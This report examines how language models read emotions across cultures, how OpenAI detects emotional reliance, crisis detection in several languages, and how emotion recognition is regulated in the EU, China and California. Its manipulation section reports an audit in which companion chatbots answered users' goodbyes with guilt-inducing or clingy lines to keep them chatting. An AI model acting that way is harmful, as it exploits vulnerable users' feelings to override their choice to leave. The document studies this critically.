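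Differences within a country matter too. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Okawa and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B with personas that varied by race, gender, income, disability and other characteristics. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenes for each of 135 emotion words without using the word. Llama then completed sentences such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". With no persona, Llama gave the exact word 15.2 per cent of the time but chose the right one of six broad groups 87.1 per cent of the time.

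Accuracy for anger was about 81 per cent with white personas and 75 to 76 per cent with Black ones, partly because the Black personas more often mistook sadness for anger. Accuracy for fear was 46 to 48 per cent with personas of women on low incomes and 53 to 57 per cent with the other personas. When the persona was physically disabled, Llama wrongly labelled 26.5 per cent of all emotions as "frustration". When answering as an Asian person, it also tended to label the unpleasant feelings in a scene as shame.

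*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* shows how Llama expects a Black or disabled observer to judge other people's feelings. The paper's lay summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, could give the impression that Llama misreads Black or disabled users, because it describes some personas as having their emotions misread. In the experiment, though, the persona is the person judging the scene, so the results don't show that Llama misreads what these users write. Llama's expectations could still affect users if a chatbot knows their background and guesses how they see a situation.

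Zhao and colleagues also tested 60 people and found some of the same patterns. Black participants more often read scenes of fear as anger, women more often read anger as fear, and both tendencies were stronger than in Llama. But each group was small, and the "correct" emotion was the one the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write about. A participant who saw anger in a scene meant to show fear disagreed with GPT-4o and may have been right.

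### From surveys to conversations

Real users usually begin by describing a particular event in their own words, rather than stating their nationality and asking how a typical compatriot would feel. Their description is often more informative than their nationality. The study of 15 countries comes closest to this situation because real people wrote the reports, but the model couldn't ask them anything. In a conversation, a chatbot that isn't sure whether the student is ashamed or afraid can ask what the parents are likely to do.

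The form of the question can also change a model's answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used each model's separate ratings of European Americans and Latin Americans to infer which group it considered more expressive, then asked it to choose between them directly. All six models changed their answer. Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi went from wrong to right, and GPT, whose ratings had shown no difference, also chose correctly. Mistral and Qwen went from right to wrong, with Qwen choosing the Latin American only 2.4 per cent of the time. Ratings may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a chatbot would give.

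The models' overly warm picture of European Americans was more stable. When they had to choose which of two emotions a European American would express more strongly, five of the six still favoured engaging emotions, in 54 to 69 per cent of choices, while Gemini chose them in 45 per cent. The error doesn't depend entirely on the rating scale, although several of these results are close to an even split.

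The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the scores don't describe the assistants people were using in late 2026. Newer models probably do much better in languages such as Amharic, because the errors there came largely from not knowing the language well. Greater ability may help less with choosing feelings that suit a particular group, especially if post-training makes a model friendlier to everyone. Even among the older models, larger ones were not always a better fit. Google's small Gemma 2 2B scored 62 per cent on Belay and colleagues' questions for the United States, two points more than GPT-4.

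## Does a mismatch of categories make emotional support worse?

A student may find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in their parents. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 4,641 people in seven countries about using AI chatbots for emotional support, such as managing stress or working through feelings.

| Country | People surveyed | Had used a chatbot for emotional support |
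|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 312 | 59.0% |
| Spain | 408 | 49.0% |
| United States | 585 | 31.5% |
| Italy | 678 | 29.2% |
| Germany | 782 | 24.6% |
| Netherlands | 936 | 20.8% |
| France | 940 | 20.2% |

These percentages describe members of an online panel and may not hold for whole populations. The researchers found between 184 and 200 users in every country, although they surveyed three times as many people in France as in the UK, so they probably kept recruiting in each country until they had about 200. Age also matters, since about 58 per cent of users were between 25 and 44, compared with 21 per cent of non-users. A country with younger respondents would therefore tend to show more use.

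About half the users wanted help with stress and anxiety, and 45 per cent said they were experimenting out of curiosity. Users gave high ratings to the chatbot's constant availability, its low cost and the chance to express feelings without human judgement. Those in the UK and the United States held the most positive views. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that chatbots may work better in English, but Spain has the second-highest share of users, so language can't fully explain who uses them. Once the researchers allowed for age, social status and similar characteristics, country accounted for only 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in users' views. All seven countries are Western, which leaves out most of the places where the tests of emotional norms found large differences.

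### How OpenAI searches conversations for emotional need

Surveys depend on what people are willing to report, so OpenAI also built a set of 25 automatic checks called EmoClassifiersV1. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes each check as a written question about a conversation, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

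Software first discards any conversation that isn't in English. The model then classifies the whole conversation on five broad questions, about loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot. A yes on a relevant question leads to narrower ones: 12 about the user's messages, six about the assistant's and two about exchanges between them. These include whether the user is seeking emotional support, whether the user would rather discuss feelings with the chatbot than with people, and whether the assistant calls the user something like "sweetie". In the basic version, a yes for one message marks the whole conversation.

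For the student's message, the model would probably answer yes on vulnerability and then on sharing personal problems. It might answer no on seeking support, because the student hasn't asked for anything. None of the 25 questions is about shame, so the system doesn't force the message into a short list of emotions, but it does rely on other norms. One question is whether the user's language would be unacceptable between people. Another is whether the assistant asks for "deeply personal" information, which could depend on where the user lives, since some places treat questions about marriage or salary as small talk and others consider them intrusive.

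OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of its own example conversations. It also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that activated the classifiers. This is reasonable evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But nobody read the users' conversations, to protect their privacy, so the researchers couldn't count how often the classifiers mislabeled them. They treat the results as descriptive statistics and accept that the classifiers will sometimes be wrong.

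Long conversations are especially prone to false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages would wrongly flag 5 per cent of five-message conversations, but 39 per cent of 50-message ones. When Phang and colleagues corrected some of their results for this, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to other users', though the general pattern stayed the same.

The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, in a version that judged each conversation as a whole, and focused on people who used voice mode heavily. Among about 6,000 such users who mostly spoke English, the majority almost never activated most of the classifiers, while a few did so in more than half their conversations. An average across all users would therefore reveal little about the people who rely on ChatGPT most. Because of the restriction to English, the study doesn't show whether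 the same cues work in Spanish or Korean.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomised trial of how chatbot use affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the four-week trial, which involved 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people had signed up, so most did not complete it.

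Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, an "engaging" voice or a "neutral" voice. They set the engaging voice to be spirited, express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral one to stay formal and composed whatever the user felt. They also assigned personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Before and after the study, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

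By the end, participants on average felt slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. People who used it for longer ended up lonelier and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, and people who had less social contact at the start tended to use it more. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact was −.22, so usage time accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change.

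For the same amount of use, people who used either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used text. But heavy users of the neutral voice had less social contact and more problematic use than heavy users of text. Participants who began with high emotional dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. No single manner was best for everyone, as one would expect if people want different feelings from an assistant. Neither of the trial's two pre-registered questions concerned culture, so the trial can't show whether a manner that helped one cultural group helped another less.

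### How OpenAI defines distress and reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) lists three areas the company wants its model to detect, which are severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI describes reliance as concerning when a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, and that 0.15 per cent, including some of the same users, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so each group would number about 1.35 million people if the rates held.

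More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or advised on the approach. They came from a network of nearly 300 who between them have practised in 60 countries. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of judgements about whether a reply was desirable. If each had called half the replies desirable at random, they would have agreed 50 per cent of the time, so on that assumption they achieved only 42 to 54 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. Some of the disagreement could reflect different ideas in, say, Lagos and Oslo about how to comfort someone. It could also come from differences between individual clinicians. OpenAI does not break down the figures by country or language.

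The definition of reliance also leaves room for cultural differences, because someone has to decide when a user is neglecting a relationship or an obligation. If the student talks to ChatGPT every evening and avoids their parents, they could be relying on it too much or rehearsing what to tell them. OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people in such cases. That would help the student if the chatbot suggested a trusted aunt or a friend, but less if it suggested the parents by default.

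Later updates have mostly dealt with risks that build up over time. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was testing models in long simulated conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. In the company's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the September model did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. These publications give no results by language, so they can't show whether the improvements reach all users equally.

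### When distress appears as pain

To recognise any of these conditions, a chatbot has to understand how the user describes distress. Clinicians use the term "idiom of distress" for a way of expressing suffering that a community recognises, such as a set phrase or a bodily complaint. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, cite a comparison in which 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression came to the clinic with bodily symptoms, against 13 per cent of white Australians. The usual explanation is that a person can seek help for pain or tiredness without the stigma of mental illness.

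Chinese patients also feel sadness, and Western patients also feel pain. *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, a study of depressed Chinese and Euro-Canadian outpatients, describes the difference as one of emphasis. It adds that earlier comparisons found a larger and more consistent gap in reports of psychological symptoms than of bodily ones. So it may be just as accurate to say that Westerners emphasise feelings unusually strongly. A developer who treats sadness as the main sign of depression and headaches as a disguise for it is using the Western pattern as the standard.

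People may also report bodily complaints for different reasons. *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults*, a review of research in the United States, found that these immigrants reported poor sleep and fatigue about twice as often as a depressed mood. It suggests that some of them had no concept of psychological distress, whereas people in East Asia may recognise the distress but avoid expressing it. If that is right, a chatbot could tactfully ask some users about a feeling they have held back, but the same question might make little sense to others.

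Questionnaires can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Detection of depression in low resource settings*, a study in Nepal, found that a standard question about appetite fitted poorly with the rest of a depression questionnaire, perhaps because stomach infections are common there. Questions about headaches or *jham-jhamaaune*, a tingling sensation, might work better. The study also cites research in Haiti, where a questionnaire built from local Kreyòl idioms performed better than translations of well-known scales. This is some of the clearest evidence that adapting categories improves detection, although it concerns questionnaires, not chatbots.

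A local idiom of distress can't simply serve as a translation of "depression". *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions*, a systematic review, found seven studies that linked idioms to psychiatric diagnoses and another seven that compared them only with broader ideas, such as "depression-like" conditions. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, a study in Bangladesh, notes that some core symptoms of depression occur around the world but that standard questionnaires can miss important parts of local distress.

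Sakai and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce the difference between bodily and psychological complaints. They told each model to answer as a depressed person from one of six countries and to choose from 14 symptoms, five of them bodily. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and instructions matched the clinical pattern. Several models chose fatigue first regardless of nationality. Prompting in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi for the Eastern characters improved the match in 15 of the 30 combinations, but made no significant difference on average.

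The models are now old, and choosing symptoms for an imaginary patient is different from understanding a real one. A model could choose fatigue for every imaginary patient with depression and still respond well to a real person who complains of headaches. But if it treats headaches only as a medical problem, it may suggest painkillers without asking how the person is coping.

### Recognising a crisis in another language

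Models can detect openly expressed suicidal thoughts quite well in several languages. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on collections of posts in six languages other than English in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*. For suicidal thoughts, the best F1 scores from prompting alone were .95 in Thai and Portuguese, .92 in Arabic and .84 in Spanish. A small Mistral model scored between .31 and .67 on the same four collections, so a company that chooses a cheap model may take a much larger risk of error.

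The collections differ in how researchers gathered and labelled them, so the scores don't show that Spanish is harder than Thai. The team also translated the posts into English and back again, which lowered most scores, including the best Spanish score, which fell from .84 to .77. A service that translates messages before checking them could lose some of the same information. Building better tools for each language is difficult because, as *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) points out, good clinical data are common in English and rare in many other languages.

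*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests two models on the same tasks in English and Chinese. The Chinese prompts generally produced more stigmatising attitudes towards mental illness and lower estimates of a case's severity. Lower estimates could lead a chatbot to offer a Chinese-speaking user too little help. But the English estimates may be too high, so a developer would need to know how accurate both are before changing either.

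People in crisis may not say so directly. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests chatbots by having one model play a person seeking help and another score the conversation. Some of the scripted users speak Mexican Spanish and hint at suicidal thoughts only through phrases such as "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point any more"). In one scenario, a woman insists that she is just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days and has given away her cat. The scoring also requires the chatbot to provide a crisis line that works in Mexico, because an American number would be of little use.

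Reliability was a bigger problem than average performance. GPT-5.5 scored 6 out of 10 for detecting a crisis in its first conversation, but averaged 9.4 over five more. Claude Opus 4.7 had the steadiest scores of the three models overall, yet its score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10 when Chacón Sartori repeated a scenario five times. The same person could therefore receive excellent information or almost none, depending on the conversation.

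There are some doubts about how these results were scored. Stricter criteria lowered the average score from 8.49 to 7.14 and changed which model came first. Two psychologists who compared a separate set of conversations agreed only 47 per cent of the time on which was better. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, the company that developed some of the measures, though none of its systems was among the three models. The published results cover only Mexican Spanish, so they don't show whether the models would have done better in English.

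### Too much concern

A chatbot can also label as distress what a community considers an ordinary complaint. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 9,587 judgements of 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Some raters belonged to the group a forum was for and knew which forum the post came from, while the others were outsiders who saw only the text. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, so the study compares communities within one country.

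Raters who belonged to the group and knew the forum were slightly more likely to agree with the community's overall judgement, with 1.18 times the odds of outsiders. If outsiders agreed 70 per cent of the time, for instance, these raters would agree about 73 per cent of the time. The design can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of knowing the forum.

The models' errors were larger and more one-sided than those of human outsiders. On posts that the community rated as showing no distress or mild distress, the freely downloadable models were right only 31 to 44 per cent of the time, mostly because they rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also exaggerated the distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Human outsiders overestimated and underestimated distress about equally often, at 18 and 19 per cent, so an outsider's perspective alone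 does not explain the models' errors. Telling the models about the community reduced the exaggeration but sometimes made them underestimate distress instead.

This weakens the case for blaming every error on cultural categories. A model that exaggerates everybody's distress needs recalibrating, and a longer list of emotions won't do that. The exaggeration could still affect groups unequally. An alarmed reply may embarrass a user who has carefully chosen restrained words more than it embarrasses a user who is used to speaking openly.

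### Would adapted replies help?

There is direct evidence that people use chatbots for emotional support and that models misjudge the emotional norms of particular groups, but the claim that this leaves users worse off is an inference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that an overly warm chatbot could seem intrusive to people who expect reserve and fail to validate the feelings of users from individualistic cultures, but their experiment didn't test either effect. The inference is plausible because a chatbot that mistakes shame for sadness may suggest the wrong remedy. But users can correct or ignore a mistaken reply, so a model's error on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that users are harmed.

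Researchers could test the inference by randomly giving people from one culture either a chatbot's usual replies or replies adapted to their norms, then comparing how they fare. The advice would need to be equally good in both. If the adapted reply also contained a better plan for telling the parents, its success would be weak evidence about the effect of emotional style.

*I Understand How You Feel* (2026) comes close to addressing part of this question. It evaluates a multilingual system designed to acknowledge people's feelings. Three native speakers rated each reply for qualities such as emotional understanding, naturalness and a non-judgemental tone. Native speakers are well placed to notice a phrase that sounds cold or excessive in their language, but their ratings alone can't separate the benefit of cultural adaptation from that of fluent writing, or show whether a person in distress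 would feel better the next day.

AI support often gets high ratings even without cultural adaptation. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated replies to accounts of verbal harassment. On perspective-taking, the AI replies averaged 4.95, compared with 4.23 for human experts and 4.11 for non-experts. Their lead over the experts was larger on action orientation, at 5.22 to 3.61. By the conversion used for ideal affect, a random AI reply would score higher than a random expert's reply about 65 per cent of the time on perspective-taking and 76 per cent on action orientation. Default AI replies can therefore be both sympathetic and practical, and an adapted version would have to improve on replies that people already rate highly.

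People may rate a reply highly and still prefer comfort from another person. In the ChatGPT survey by Phang and colleagues, only a minority found talking to the chatbot more comfortable than talking face to face, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode. A model can learn to write a reply that suits a family's norms, but it can't give the student their parents' forgiveness or a friend's company.

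For someone who is ashamed, though, it can help that a chatbot isn't part of the community, because the student loses no standing by telling ChatGPT about the exam. If the student would otherwise tell nobody, even a slightly misjudged reply could be useful, as long as it makes the conversation with the parents easier and doesn't become a way to keep avoiding it.

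## Can emotion detection be used to manipulate users, and what does the law forbid?

A student who tells a chatbot what they can't tell their parents also reveals when they are easy to influence. A company could use that information to help the student or to keep them talking. Either kind of reply might sound warm, so telling them apart requires a definition of manipulation.

### Comfort, persuasion and manipulation

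Influence is manipulative if it uses a person's feelings to get around their judgement, for an aim they haven't accepted. Comfort also works on feelings, but for the person's own good. Honest persuasion relies on true and relevant reasons, though it can still stir strong emotion. For example, a chatbot's warning may frighten a user who has taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, but that fear is proportionate to the danger.

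Suppose the student tells the chatbot they are going to bed. The reply "One exam doesn't decide your life" is comfort. "Tell your parents before the school does, because they'll want to hear it from you" is persuasion, and the student can check the reason against what they know of their parents. "Nobody understands you the way I do, so stay a little longer" is manipulation if it is meant to lengthen the session. It plays on the student's fear of going home and gives no good reason to stay up.

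A rough test for manipulation is whether a reply would still work if the chatbot explained its purpose. Comfort usually would, but a plea to stay probably wouldn't if the student knew that the company earns more from longer chats. The test isn't perfect, since a tactful white lie fails it too.

Under this definition, a reply can be manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it. In Tencent's RLVER experiment, a fully satisfied character thanks the chatbot and says goodbye, so training rewards conversations that end that way. A company that rewarded minutes of use would treat the same goodbye as a failure. Its chatbot might then learn to plead with users to stay, even though no employee wrote a pleading line.

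### Why a wrong label can still pay

Software that infers a user's feelings can change what a chatbot says and when it says it. The software could label the emotion in each message, choose a reply to suit the label, record whether the user kept chatting or bought something, and favor the replies that led to either result. A user labelled lonely might get an affectionate message late in the evening, or a subscription offer just after describing a bad day.

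Pillay reports in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’* that AI companies are getting better at detecting emotion in people's voices while they explore advertising and other ways to make money. The title comes from Rosalind Picard, the MIT professor who founded the field of affective computing. Her worry is reasonable because companies would have both the means and a motive to target people by mood, though that isn't evidence that they do.

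Targeting of this kind can pay even when the labels are poor. Suppose 1,000 users say goodbye, and a classifier labels 300 of them sad. Only 120 really are, and the other 180 are tired, bored or ashamed. A plain goodbye would keep 5 per cent of the 300 talking, while a clingy reply keeps 20 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) The clingy reply gains the company

300 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 45 users

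who would otherwise have left. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the label was right. The company would conclude that its "sad" label works, although it is wrong about most of the people who receive it.

Errors matter more when the aim is to help the student than when it is only to keep them online, because a reply that puzzles or annoys them may keep them online just as well.

The classifier is worth having only if the users it labels respond differently from everyone else. If the clingy reply gained 15 percentage points with all 1,000 users, the company could send it to all of them without paying to detect their moods.

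### What companion apps did when users said goodbye

The best evidence comes from apps that sell companionship. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They define emotional manipulation more narrowly than above, as a message sent after the user has signalled that they are leaving, which evokes a specific emotion and is meant to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

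They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. They searched for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" for "got to go", and found farewells in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest did, so the most involved users are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

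The team then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, the user's side sent four messages and then a goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply to the goodbye. Two of them read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories. PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none in any of its replies.

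The study's headline figure of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish, but the average across all six apps is 31 per cent. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

GPT-4o wrote the user's messages and the researchers drew each goodbye from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The apps' replies were real, so they are still evidence of how the apps behave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been possessive by design. The audit therefore can't show whether a company wanted its chatbots to try to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

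### Ninety-eight seconds

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

The table combines the audit with the experiment. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

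| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Suggests the chatbot will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
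| Holds the user back, as if physically | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, a large multiple because hardly anyone answers a plain farewell. The best line gained about 82 seconds and three to four messages. That is a small effect on one evening, but a company with millions of users would notice it.

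Jessie sent the same line to everyone in a group, whatever they had said or felt. The software only had to recognise that a user was leaving, which it could have done with the researchers' list of 60 expressions. So the experiment is evidence that emotional language can keep people in a chat, but it can't show whether detecting their moods would keep them there longer.

The plain farewell also ended the conversation politely, while each of the manipulative replies gave the user something to respond to. A neutral question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the chat, might have kept people talking too. No group received one, so the experiment can't show whether people stayed because of the emotional content or because they had something to answer.

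The participants' reports support part of this doubt. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, apparently because they were objecting, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects, although some of the lines seem designed to cause guilt. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people usually feel guilt towards those they are close to, and the participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might react differently.

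The team also read 250 conversations in which people had replied after the manipulative line. Three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely. Some offered to come back later, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". These people were extending the conversation while trying to end it, so the extra minutes are weak evidence that they wanted to stay.

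In a further experiment with 1,160 participants, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy a longer chat. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Their ratings averaged 74 out of 100 after the reply that held the user back, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after "one more thing". The last two weren't significantly different. Customers therefore can't be relied on to leave over the tactic that works best, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

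### Six tactics, one country

All participants in these experiments were in the United States, and the Cleverbot conversations came from users in the United States and Canada. The apps have users in many countries, but the goodbyes in the audit were English phrases such as "It's time for me to head out". The study therefore doesn't show whether people elsewhere would find the same replies manipulative, or stay longer because of them.

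The two researchers who sorted the replies agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the categories in the same way, but not that a user in Tehran or Manila would sort the replies as they did. "You're leaving already?" belongs to the most common category, yet in many families a host who didn't say it would seem cold. Where guests expect their hosts to protest two or three times before they go, the line may be ordinary good manners. It could also be more effective at keeping users from leaving in those cultures, if people feel obliged to answer each protest.

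Guilt is another reason to test the tactics elsewhere. In a diary study by Kitayama and colleagues, Japanese participants felt engaging emotions, such as guilt, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as anger. A line like "I exist solely for you" made some Americans angry and apparently made few feel guilty. In Japan, guilt might be more common, or people might find such an open display of need so odd that they leave sooner. Either result would matter to a regulator deciding which tactics to forbid.

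### What the EU restricts

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. These data come from measuring the body or its movements, including a person's face, voice, heartbeat or way of walking. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

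The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret it as covering only emotion inferred from such data, for consistency with the rest of the Act. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotion from someone's typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the content of a written text. A school could therefore run a program that labels the sentence "I cannot face my parents" as sad, but not one that reaches the same label from how hesitantly the student typed it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could still read the ban more broadly.

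Recital 44, one of the passages that give the reasons for the Act, cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, particularly because the expression of emotion varies considerably "across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". It lists the main weaknesses as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests to facial expressions in a 2019 review, which the guidelines cite in a footnote.

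Besides accuracy, the recital refers to privacy and discrimination. The ban covers work and education because employees and students have little power to refuse, and the Commission's examples reflect this. A call centre may not use voice software to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. A school may not require students to use a language-learning app that reads emotions, though a person may choose to use one.

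Recital 18 of the AI Act gives happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions. This list suits the student better than Ekman's six because it includes shame and separates it from embarrassment. The Commission treats the list as open-ended, so a company can't escape the rules by inventing a new label or calling anger an "attitude".

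The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, mainly so that carmakers can detect sleepy drivers. But research on idioms of distress found that some people describe depression chiefly as tiredness or pain. A device that detects exhaustion in a worker's voice could therefore pick up emotional suffering while staying outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The Act also distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion, which Barrett would probably welcome. Counting a newsreader's smiles becomes emotion recognition only when the system infers an emotion from them, such as happiness.

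Companies may use emotion recognition outside work and education, but the Act classifies it as high-risk and attaches extra duties. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

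The duty to inform people was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, by the first exposure at the latest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a message, shown before a computer game starts, warning players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The AI Act doesn't require the message to explain why, although data protection law has its own rules about stating purposes. An unlawful use of emotion recognition remains unlawful even if people are told about it.

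The AI Act's emotion recognition rules apply to chatbots only when they infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) say that the Act doesn't specifically class language-based AI companions as high-risk, but a companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be. The emotion recognition rules would therefore apply to a companion that scores a student's voice for shame, but not to one the student only types to.

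### What China requires

China's regulators have gone in nearly the opposite direction. In December 2025 they published draft rules for AI that simulates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. GDN Online reported that the draft would require providers to warn users against excessive use and step in at signs of addiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy beyond its early focus on controlling content. It said an important uncertainty was whether the rules would cover only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots.

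Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. According to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction with the public in China. The word "continuing" probably excludes a shopping assistant that apologises for a late parcel. It is less clear whether the measures cover a general assistant that someone confides in every night.

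Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use, give users control over their data and prevent its misuse. China therefore requires some emotion detection, while the EU treats it mainly as a hazard.

The reason is a fear of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as the risks the authorities identified. *Heart meets bot* (闫, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports a Chinese survey of 8,563 schoolchildren in which 35 per cent chatted with AI or confided in it. Of the young AI users, 21.5 per cent said they would rather talk to AI than to real people.

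### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243* that the law covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts several common kinds of chatbot that perform only certain tasks.

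AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* says the law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, keep protocols for preventing content about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis notifications. A company can hardly issue a crisis notification without recognising a crisis, so in practice the law requires companies to detect an extreme state, but not to monitor users' emotions in general. It also lets injured people sue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it was the first enacted companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors.

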